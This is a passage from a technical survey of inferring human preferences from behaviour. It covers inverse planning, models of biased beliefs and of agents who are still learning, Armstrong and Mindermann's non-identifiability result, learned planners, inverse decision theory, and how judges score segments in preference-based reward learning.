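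After three walks in which the agent chose donuts twice and the café once, the learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Without the bias in its model, the learner inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

### Comparing the inferences with people's

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations. They knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen it choose the vegetarian café twice. When the agent stopped for donuts, they gave the highest rating to the explanation that it had given in to temptation, and when it took the long way round, to the explanation that it was avoiding temptation.

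In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the agent knew. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the people and for the model, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains the walks only within a narrow range of rewards, as in the donut example.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's confidence of 0.59. But the 54% has a margin of error of seven percentage points either way, so people in general may be evenly split. The two figures also measure different things, since the 54% is a share of people rather than a degree of confidence.

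These experiments show that the model's explanations are similar to the ones people give, but they can't show that the explanations are correct, because the agent in the gridworld is fictional and has no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world responds

An agent may know where everything is and still be wrong about what its actions will do. A driver on an icy road may brake too late because they expect the car to stop sooner. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model this kind of mistake. They assume that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, but works out the value of each action for the world as it imagines it:

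$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$\hat T$ is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s')$ is the value of state $s'$, the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s',a')}$ over all actions $a'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets $\hat T$ to the environment's true transition probabilities and fits $R$.

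Reddy and colleagues first fit $\hat T$ by watching the agent perform tasks whose rewards they already know, then hold $\hat T$ fixed and infer the reward in new tasks. They have to fit $\hat T$ to the actions the agent chose, because what happened after each action differs from what the agent expected.

The first stage needs more than one task. If the agent has a single target, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the agent thinks every action leads straight to the target. With several targets, the same $\hat T$ has to explain movements towards all of them, which rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting $\hat T$ to outcomes that some real action could produce. This usually helps when the agent's beliefs are wrong in the same way everywhere, but has mixed effects when the errors vary from place to place.

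They tested reward inference on simulated agents in a grid of 49 squares, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The agents were wrong about which button moved them in which direction. A learner that assumed the agents knew the controls failed to recover their rewards, while one that used the fitted $\hat T$ succeeded. A third learner, which estimated the rewards and $\hat T$ at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Joint inference therefore works best when some of the data determine one of the unknowns, as the "open" sign does in the café example.

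Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The learner searched for a version of the game's physics in which their play would have made sense, and found one that ran more slowly than the real game. To help the players, the software then replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player's command would have done in the slower game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

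Reddy and colleagues take this as support for the fitted beliefs, but the assistance also made the spacecraft fly 30% more slowly on average, and a slower game may be easier whatever the player believes about its physics. They tested reward inference only in simulation, not with people. They also used at most seven adjustable parameters to model beliefs about continuous motion, and they say that larger models would need better constraints.

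### Deciding what to include

If the designer leaves something that influences the agent out of the model, the learner is likely to attribute its effect to a preference. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* gives the example of two people sharing several dishes. A standard inverse-planning model infers that each of them wanted to eat several dishes. It has no variable for their relationship, which may be why they are sharing. The paper adds a relationship variable, which changes the cost of acting together, much as a wall changes the cost of walking somewhere.

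The model could also include the agent's limited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) discusses a theory called value-guided construal, in which people save attention by planning with a simplified picture of the world. If a driver's picture leaves out a parked van, driving close to the van isn't evidence that the driver doesn't mind being near vans.

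The designer also has to decide what the noise means. So far, it has stood for the agent's errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices read it differently. In their models the agent always picks its best option, but its choices look random because the observer doesn't know all the factors behind them. With a standard assumption about these unseen factors, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, so the two readings fit the data equally well. However, they call for different behaviour from an assistant. A navigation system should correct someone who takes an unusual route by mistake, but not someone who is stopping to collect a parcel.

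Every extra variable also slows the inference, because the learner must work out how the agent would plan under each setting it considers. Rawat and Rust note that one step of a basic planning algorithm takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Describing a situation with six quantities, each with ten possible values, gives a million states. With five actions, a single step needs around five trillion operations, and the algorithm needs many steps for each setting.

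Evans and colleagues could check every combination on a coarse grid of values because their map was tiny. Larger problems need shortcuts. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) stores separate probabilities for where the agent thinks each object is, instead of a probability for every arrangement of all the objects. Five objects that could each be in ten places then need 50 numbers instead of 100,000. However, the model cannot represent an agent who thinks that the keys are wherever the wallet is.

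### Agents who are still learning

The hidden variables can also change while the learner is observing the agent. Someone using a new music service may not yet know which genres they like, and someone operating a new robot is still finding out how it moves. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) handles this by adding a rule for how the agent learns.

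For each possible reward function, the learner replays the agent's history. It calculates how likely an agent with that reward function would be to make the first recorded attempt. It then calculates what reward the agent would have received, updates the agent's simulated knowledge, and moves on to the second attempt. Each reward function predicts a different course of learning, and the learner favours the one that matches the recorded changes in behaviour.

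This can make a beginner more informative than an expert. Giles and Chan describe a choice between two actions, where A usually produces an apple and B usually produces a banana. If each action instead produces either fruit half the time, an agent who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. But a beginner who tries A and gets an apple will tend to repeat A if it likes apples and switch to B if it doesn't. If a liked fruit raises the agent's estimate for that action to 1, a disliked fruit lowers it to −1 and $\beta = 1$, an apple-lover will repeat A 73% of the time and a banana-lover 27% of the time. Seeing a single repeat raises the probability that the agent prefers apples from 50% to 73%.

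Giles and Chan found the same effect in larger simulations. In one environment, they chose four reward functions that all lead a fully informed Boltzmann agent to behave identically. The learner got no information about which reward was correct from watching such an agent for 500 attempts, but it could identify the reward almost with certainty from watching a beginner with $\beta = 5$. In a five-by-five gridworld, beginners revealed more than experts when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but experts revealed more when choices were less noisy ($\beta = 10$). Beginners can reveal more because they show how they react to many different outcomes, while an expert provides much the same information on every attempt.

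These advantages depend on the learner modelling the agent as still learning. In the gridworld, a learner that treated beginners as experts ended barely more confident in the true reward than it began. These experiments used only simulated agents, and the learner was usually given their exact learning rule, which would not be available for a person.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate the learning rule from data with a neural network. They assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal given what the person currently believes, and fit the rule that best explains how the actions change. They trained the network on recordings of 12 people steering a robot arm with hand gestures. The robot then used the rule to choose movements that would teach 10 other people how it responded. Those people steered closer to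 the ideal path with this teaching than without it, although they didn't report noticing any improvement. The experiment didn't test whether the rule helps to infer preferences.

### What can be proved about learning agents

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* asks what a learner can be sure of without knowing the agent's exact learning rule. It considers two weaker assumptions. The first is that the agent has *no regret*. Its regret is the difference between the total reward it would have received by always taking the best action and the total it did receive:

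$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t) \le f(T)$$

An agent has no regret if the bound $f(T)$ grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, for example, the average loss is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

The second assumption is that the agent converges to a Boltzmann policy, because the total error in the reward estimates it acts on also grows more slowly than $T$.

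The paper considers three things the learner might want to know. A guarantee is possible if the learner's own total error grows more slowly than $T$:

| What the learner wants to know | No-regret agent | Agent converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Listed as open |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann agent would choose each action | Impossible | Listed as open |
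| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

A learner can easily find a no-regret agent's best action by guessing that the agent's last action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. The learner then copies the agent one step late, so it loses at most 1 more than the agent does. If the agent moves between several states, the learner copies the agent's last action in each state and loses at most 1 more per state.

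The learner can't discover the rewards of the other actions. Suppose the agent takes the same action every time. It has no regret if that action has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, but it also has no regret if all the actions are equally good. However long the learner watches, any guess will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases. Similarly, if a colleague orders the soup every day, we learn that they like nothing on the menu better, but not what to bring them when the soup runs out. This is a serious gap for a learner that has to act in new situations.

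An agent that converges to a Boltzmann policy fills this gap through its mistakes. It keeps taking every action now and then, and takes better actions more often. The learner counts how often the agent has taken each action and converts the proportions $p(a)$ into rewards:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \text{the average of } \log p \text{ over all actions}\Big)$$

If the agent has chosen three actions 60, 30 and 10 times and $\beta = 1$, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Only the differences matter, so the formula sets the average to zero. The agent's early choices distort the proportions, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the total error in the agent's own estimates grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster.

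The guarantee holds only if the learner knows $\beta$ and the agent has tried every action at least once. Its bound also becomes very loose when the agent rarely takes some actions, and a careful agent will rarely take the worst ones.

The two open cases concern better bounds. If a learner's estimate of every reward is within $\delta$ of the truth, it can lose at most $2\delta$ by choosing the action it thinks is best. So when there is only one state, the result for rewards already gives some guarantee about the best action, but with the same weakness for rare actions. The paper conjectures a bound without that weakness.

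The paper contains proofs but no data from people, who may not satisfy either assumption. To follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, an agent would eventually have to know the value of every action, including those it rarely takes. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

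## What behaviour cannot settle, and learning the biases from data

A hand-written model of biases can only include the biases its designer thought of. Without such a model, a learner would have to infer the reward function and the planner together from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible, because every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

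### Someone who always goes left

Suppose someone comes to the same fork in the road every day and always goes left. Here are three explanations:

| How the person chooses | Reward for left | Reward for right | What a learner that believes this will do for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Send them left |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Send them right |
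| Goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Treat both ways as equally good |

All three predict every left turn with certainty, so more walks never change their relative probabilities.

The same trick works for any agent. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the agent takes in state $s$, and define a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the agent does:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

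Given $R_\pi$, a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. So does a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, if we give it $-R_\pi$. A planner that ignores its reward function and outputs $\pi$ is compatible with any reward function, including one under which everything the agent does is disastrous.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation can't help. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which actions are best. Some ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. But when the planner is unknown, the reward function is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited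 data would not determine it.

A learner that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the learner follows, some reward function makes it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. Suppose that one direction at the fork is worth 1 and the other −1, but we don't know which. If we always send the person left, we lose 2 when they wanted to go right. If we toss a coin, we lose 1 on average either way, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

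### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. "They like going left" sounds simpler than "they hate going left and always do what they hate". Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Here, the program has to produce a planner and a reward function.

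The shortest program that encodes a planner and reward function fitting the agent's behaviour can be used to produce the agent's policy, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three odd explanations. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra lines take 200 bits, each odd explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits.

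Simplicity is even less help in telling a reward function from its negative. If we reverse the signs of both the correct reward and the planner's response to it, we get an agent that behaves identically but wants the opposite. The programs describing the two agents are almost the same length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so even a 20-bit difference would favour the shorter program by about a million to one. But which program is shorter depends on details of the programming language, such as whether it has a built-in command to find the largest value or the smallest.

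Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation, meaning one that agrees with people's judgements about rationality, is probably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. They mention an experiment on *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's judgement. The last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to include details like this, while a planner that ignores rewards has no biases to describe. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different order. Choosing one set of judgements therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

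They call this last claim a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which would itself solve much of the problem. The argument also has a gap, since a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If people really have goals and pursue them with a flawed planner, a program containing both might be as short as any other. But this would not solve the problem of the reversed signs.

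Other definitions of simplicity don't help much either. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. If we ask only for a simple reward function, we get a reward of zero everywhere. If we ask only for a simple planner, we get one that takes the highest immediate reward, and all the complexity moves into the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes these solutions, but still allows planners that ignore the reward in some states and take the highest immediate reward in others.

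### Normative assumptions

The learner therefore has to assume something about the agent's reward function or planner that it cannot deduce from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. Examples include the Boltzmann rule and each bias in a hand-written model.

At the fork, we might assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the possibility that the person hates going left, but not that they go left out of habit. Suppose we leave a £20 note on the right-hand path and the person goes right to pick it up. If we assume that they want the money, we learn that they respond to rewards, so their usual left turn probably reflects a preference too. Without that assumption, the detour could also come from a planner that ignores rewards but includes the rule "go right if there is a banknote".

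Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as well, so they must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many of these assumptions a learner would need. A designer could start by labelling a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, these labels give the learner a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can learn much more from novels and psychology papers. Without that rough idea, the texts are only more behaviour to predict. A learner could explain a dishonest politician's speech about their values without taking any of it as true, and could treat everyone else's words the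 same way.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a learner to separate them from a few examples. We call it a preference when someone pays more for chocolate that tastes better, but a bias, anchoring, when they pay more after seeing a high number. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite different from other biases such as hindsight bias. A learner that generalises from a few labels could easily misclassify new cases.

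In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone smokes every day but approves of an assistant that hides their cigarettes, the two kinds of evidence conflict. If their preferences and beliefs are the same in both cases, a bias must explain the difference. Martin expects the learner to need fewer labels with this method, but still some. The comparison can't reveal a bias that affects actions and approval equally, or show which of the two is closer to what the person wants. People can approve of things because they sound respectable, so approval may not be the better guide.

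### Reading the agent's algorithm

Knowing how an agent makes its decisions can let us distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob, who can only beat it if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

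Alice may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might see that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%, which would suggest that she wants money. Or we might see that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%, which would suggest that she wants Bob to win.

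However, this only works if we know what the parts of the algorithm mean. A variable named "chance of winning" may represent something else, and the parts of a human brain don't come with names at all. In another comment on Armstrong's post, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Armstrong took up the question in a second post, also called *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of access to an agent:

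| Level of access | What we can see | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the agent does in any situation | Which algorithm produces the behaviour |
| White-box | The algorithm, its modules and the connections between them | Which modules, if any, are beliefs or preferences |
| Structured white-box | The algorithm, with labels that say what each module does | – |

Complete access to one level doesn't let us infer the next, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and we can label the same algorithm in many ways. Suppose an agent has two modules that both receive observations and influence its choice of action. We could call either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the diagram. We could also draw the boundaries so that the "action selector" contains almost the whole agent and the "preferences" module only passes information along, which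 is the earlier case of the planner that ignores rewards.

We can narrow the choice by assuming more about what the labels mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Armstrong argues that we have to supply these assumptions ourselves, since neither the agent's behaviour nor its code contains them.

One commenter objected that there may be no preferences module to find. Observers might calculate an agent's preferences from many parts of its algorithm, even though the algorithm itself never calculates them. Someone replied that preferences are indeed a way of interpreting an agent, but some interpretations may still be clearer or more useful than others. If so, the learner has to look for a useful description of the agent, and the designer has to decide what the description should be useful for.

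Another objection was that dividing an agent into modules often makes it simpler to describe. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, almost every player starts moving in the opposite direction. This is much easier to explain if we treat each team's goal separately from its tactics. The reply was that the division that gives the shortest description need not be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that separating them may seem simple to us only because we already think about other people this way.

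The hockey example gives good reason to expect that a compact description of an agent that adapts to new situations will include something like goals. It helps less with anchoring, because it isn't clear whether that effect belongs with the goals or the tactics. Armstrong accepted that a learner might also find it simple to separate preferences from the rest, and thought the question worth investigating empirically.

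### Learning the planner

If the learner has to make some normative assumptions, weak ones are safer than strong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when a designer assumes the wrong bias. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated how long the work would take. But a learner that explains everything by impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

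Shah and colleagues instead train a neural network to imitate the agent's planner. They assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, so the same planner has to explain its behaviour on many maps. This assumption isn't enough, because an agent that always minimises its rewards is also consistent from map to map. Their Algorithm 1 therefore also assumes that the learner knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks, and their Algorithm 2 that the agent is close to optimal.

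The network imitates *value iteration*, a standard planning method that works out how good each square of a map is by repeatedly combining its reward with the values of the squares around it. The network's input is a map and a reward function, and its output is the probability of each move in each square. It has adjustable weights $\theta$, and the learner fits them with the same loss as in behaviour cloning, except that the policy now comes from the planner:

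$$L(\theta, R) = -\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log f_\theta(a \mid s, w_i, R_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a map, $R_i$ is the reward function for that map, and $a$ is the agent's move in square $s$. The learner can reduce this loss by changing the weights, the rewards or both.

Algorithm 1 has two steps:

1. Fit the weights on the maps where the rewards are known.
2. Keep the weights fixed and find the rewards that best explain the agent's moves on the other maps.

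Algorithm 2 has no known rewards, so it begins with a simulated agent:

1. Create random maps and rewards, and calculate what an optimal agent would do.
2. Train the network to imitate this optimal agent.
3. Use the trained network to make a first estimate of the real agent's rewards.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together until they fit the real agent's moves.

Algorithm 2 starts the planner as a maximiser, which serves as a normative assumption. The loss does not prevent the planner from becoming a minimiser, but this is unlikely if the planner changes gradually from that starting point.

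### How well the learned planners worked

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes sent the agent sideways. They used 12 simulated agents. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two misjudged where their moves would take them (one overconfident and one underconfident). The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added to their choices.

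The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each agent. Each was a complete policy for a map, showing what the agent would do in every square, so it contained much more information than a single path through the map. Algorithm 1 used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 used all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 policies from the simulated optimal agent.

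To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest possible true reward this earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann-rational one and inferred rewards without adapting it to the real agent. The first two columns below average their results over the six agents of each kind:

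| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from a rational planner) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the rational start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

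Overall, both algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. But for agents without noise, they did barely better than assuming that the agent was optimal, even though five of these six agents had a systematic bias. For noisy agents, Algorithm 2 did barely better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So most of Algorithm 2's advantage seems to come from working out whether the agent is noisy, rather than from learning the agent's particular bias.

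Algorithm 1 gives better evidence that a learner can discover a bias. For the noisy naive discounter, it earned 98.5% of the possible reward, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption. The result for the noisy sophisticated discounter was similar. But the algorithm did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption for the noisy overconfident agent, and it needs thousands of cases where the agent's reward is already known.

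Without the rational start, Algorithm 2 scored only 2.6%. The score was exactly the same for each of the 12 agents, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had very little to do with their behaviour. This is a practical example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe in theory. The planner could account for all of the behaviour whatever the reward was, so the behaviour did not constrain the reward.

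Imitating a planner with a neural network also reduces the reward recovered. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner for an optimal agent, they recovered 98.1% of the possible reward from that agent, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. (Their text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but that figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the weights and rewards in turn.) They conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner.

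This holds for agents without noise, for which the exact planner averaged 95.8%. For noisy agents it averaged 48.1%, and for the Boltzmann version of the optimal agent it fell to 8.7%. Its average over all 12 agents was 71.9%, well below both learned planners. An exact planner is therefore a better choice if the designer knows roughly how noisy the agent is, even if the planner leaves out a mild bias, but a learned planner is safer if the designer doesn't know.

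The experiments used simulated agents in simple mazes, and nobody could collect 8,000 complete policies from one person. Shah and colleagues say that the algorithms can also use ordinary recordings of behaviour, but they didn't test how many recordings the algorithms would need. They also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks, which would violate the assumption both algorithms share.

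### Good predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves on new maps, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. For the optimal agent, the results were almost the reverse of those for reward:

| Method | Possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
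| Algorithm 2 without the rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version that best predicted the agent's behaviour learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. A designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would pick it over the one that recovered the agent's rewards almost perfectly.

The exact planner scores low partly because of ties. If the goal is three squares up and three squares to the right, an agent can often go up first or right first and arrive just as quickly. A planner that picks the wrong order mispredicts many of the moves even though it has the right goal. A network trained freely on the agent's moves can learn which way the agent usually goes without learning why, which is useful for predicting the agent but not for helping it.

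A test of an inferred reward therefore needs to measure how much the observed agent gains when the learner acts on that reward. This is easy in a simulation, where we know the true reward. With people, we need some cases where we are confident about what they want, which is another normative assumption.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Observing more revealing decisions can also make preferences easier to identify. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* studies choices between two options where one is correct but the person can't be sure which. The paper calls the problem of inferring preferences from these choices *inverse decision theory*.

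Its main example is a doctor in an emergency department who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Only the ratio of these costs affects the decision, so we can make them add up to one. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treating the patient has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and not treating them has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. Treatment is the better choice when

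$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad \text{that is, when } q \ge c$$

The doctor's preference, $c$, is therefore the probability at which they start to treat. If a doctor treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk, $c$ must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. A value of 0.1 means the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

We can't learn $c$ from how a doctor treats patients with an obvious diagnosis. Every competent doctor treats someone who is certainly having a heart attack and doesn't treat someone who certainly isn't, however bad they consider each mistake. The paper proves that no method can reliably estimate $c$ from such cases, however many it observes.

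To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, the learner needs to see a decision just above the threshold and another just below it. The number of decisions this takes depends on how common these close calls are. Let $p_c$ be their density, so that at least a fraction $p_c\,\epsilon$ of patients have a risk within $\epsilon$ above the threshold, and the same fraction within $\epsilon$ below it. The chance of missing one of these ranges in $m$ decisions is at most $e^{-m p_c \epsilon}$. To keep the total chance of failure below $\delta$, it is enough to observe

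$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions. For 95% confidence, this gives:

| How common close calls are | To find $c$ within 0.05 | To find $c$ within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 ($p_c = 1$) | 74 decisions | 369 decisions |
| Close calls are ten times rarer ($p_c = 0.1$) | 738 decisions | 3,689 decisions |

The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no method can reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor.

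The formula can still apply when the doctor isn't optimal. Suppose the doctor is in a hurry and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best decisions possible with those two measurements. If the learner has this information, it can calculate the risk from the same measurements and use the formula as before. The one technical condition is that raising $c$ may change decisions from treating to not treating, but never the reverse.

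If the learner doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, it has to infer them too. The number of decisions it needs then grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. The learner can still confuse doctors who use different measurements unless a further condition holds. Roughly, if the doctor's decisions match those of a doctor with other measurements at the true value of $c$, they must not differ clearly from them at nearby values.

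The learner could check whether a doctor applies the same standard to different groups by estimating $c$ separately for patients with and without insurance. If the two estimates differ by more than their margin of error, the doctor is weighing the same mistakes differently for the two groups.

These results rest on normative assumptions, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The paper assumes that the doctor prefers correct decisions to mistakes, which excludes a minimiser, and makes the best decisions possible with the information they use. Assuming that the doctor is *nearly* optimal would not be enough. A doctor with $c = 0.10$ who treats only patients above 11% loses very little by it, but makes the same decisions as a doctor with $c = 0.11$, so we could not distinguish them even with unlimited data.

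The learner also has to know the true risks, and the doctor has to judge them correctly from the information they use. Suppose a doctor with $c = 0.10$ thinks every patient's risk is twice as high as it really is. The doctor will start treating patients at a true risk of 5%, so the learner will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it nine times as bad.

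## Modelling what a judge believes when comparing segments

A judge who compares segments can mislead a learner through a mistaken belief, just as a doctor who overestimates risks can. A segment usually ends before the task is finished, so the judge has to guess what would have happened next and may guess wrong. How much harm a wrong guess does depends on how the judge scores segments and how the learner models that scoring.

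### Three ways to score a segment

The Bradley–Terry formula uses a score for each segment, and there are three main accounts of what that score is. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total if the agent takes action $a$ first. A segment has $T$ steps and ends in state $s_T$.

| Account | Score | What it assumes about the judge's beliefs |
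|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ | Beliefs about what happens after the clip make no difference |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$ | The judge knows how the environment responds and which actions are best |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | The judge expects some future reward $V(s_T)$, rightly or wrongly |

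Christiano and colleagues used partial return, and most later work has followed them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed *regret*, the negative of cumulative advantage. The best available action adds no regret, so a segment of perfect decisions has zero regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) developed the account based on bootstrapped return.

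Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the car has lost no reward. In the second, the car avoids a crash but is scraped, and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

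Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return are closely related. If nothing in the environment happens by chance, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

When both segments start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels too. A judge with correct beliefs then gives the same answers under either account. The accounts differ when luck affects the outcome. A segment in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket has a high bootstrapped return, but it also has a high regret because buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

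These distinctions matter mainly for tasks with many steps. When judges compare complete responses from a language model, the usual methods treat each response as a single step, and the accounts are nearly identical.

### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy use the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly to show how a judge's beliefs affect their answers. Each step gives a reward of −1. Segment A takes one step towards the left edge of the grid, and segment B takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. Their partial returns are −1 and −2, so a judge who follows partial return chooses A 73% of the time, even though A leads away from the treasure.

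A judge who thinks ahead may choose differently. Suppose the grid is a row of eight squares, with a treasure worth 10 on square 8. The robot starts on square 2, so A ends on square 1 and B on square 4. One judge thinks the left edge is a dead end, while another thinks the grid wraps around, so a robot moving left from square 1 reappears on square 8.

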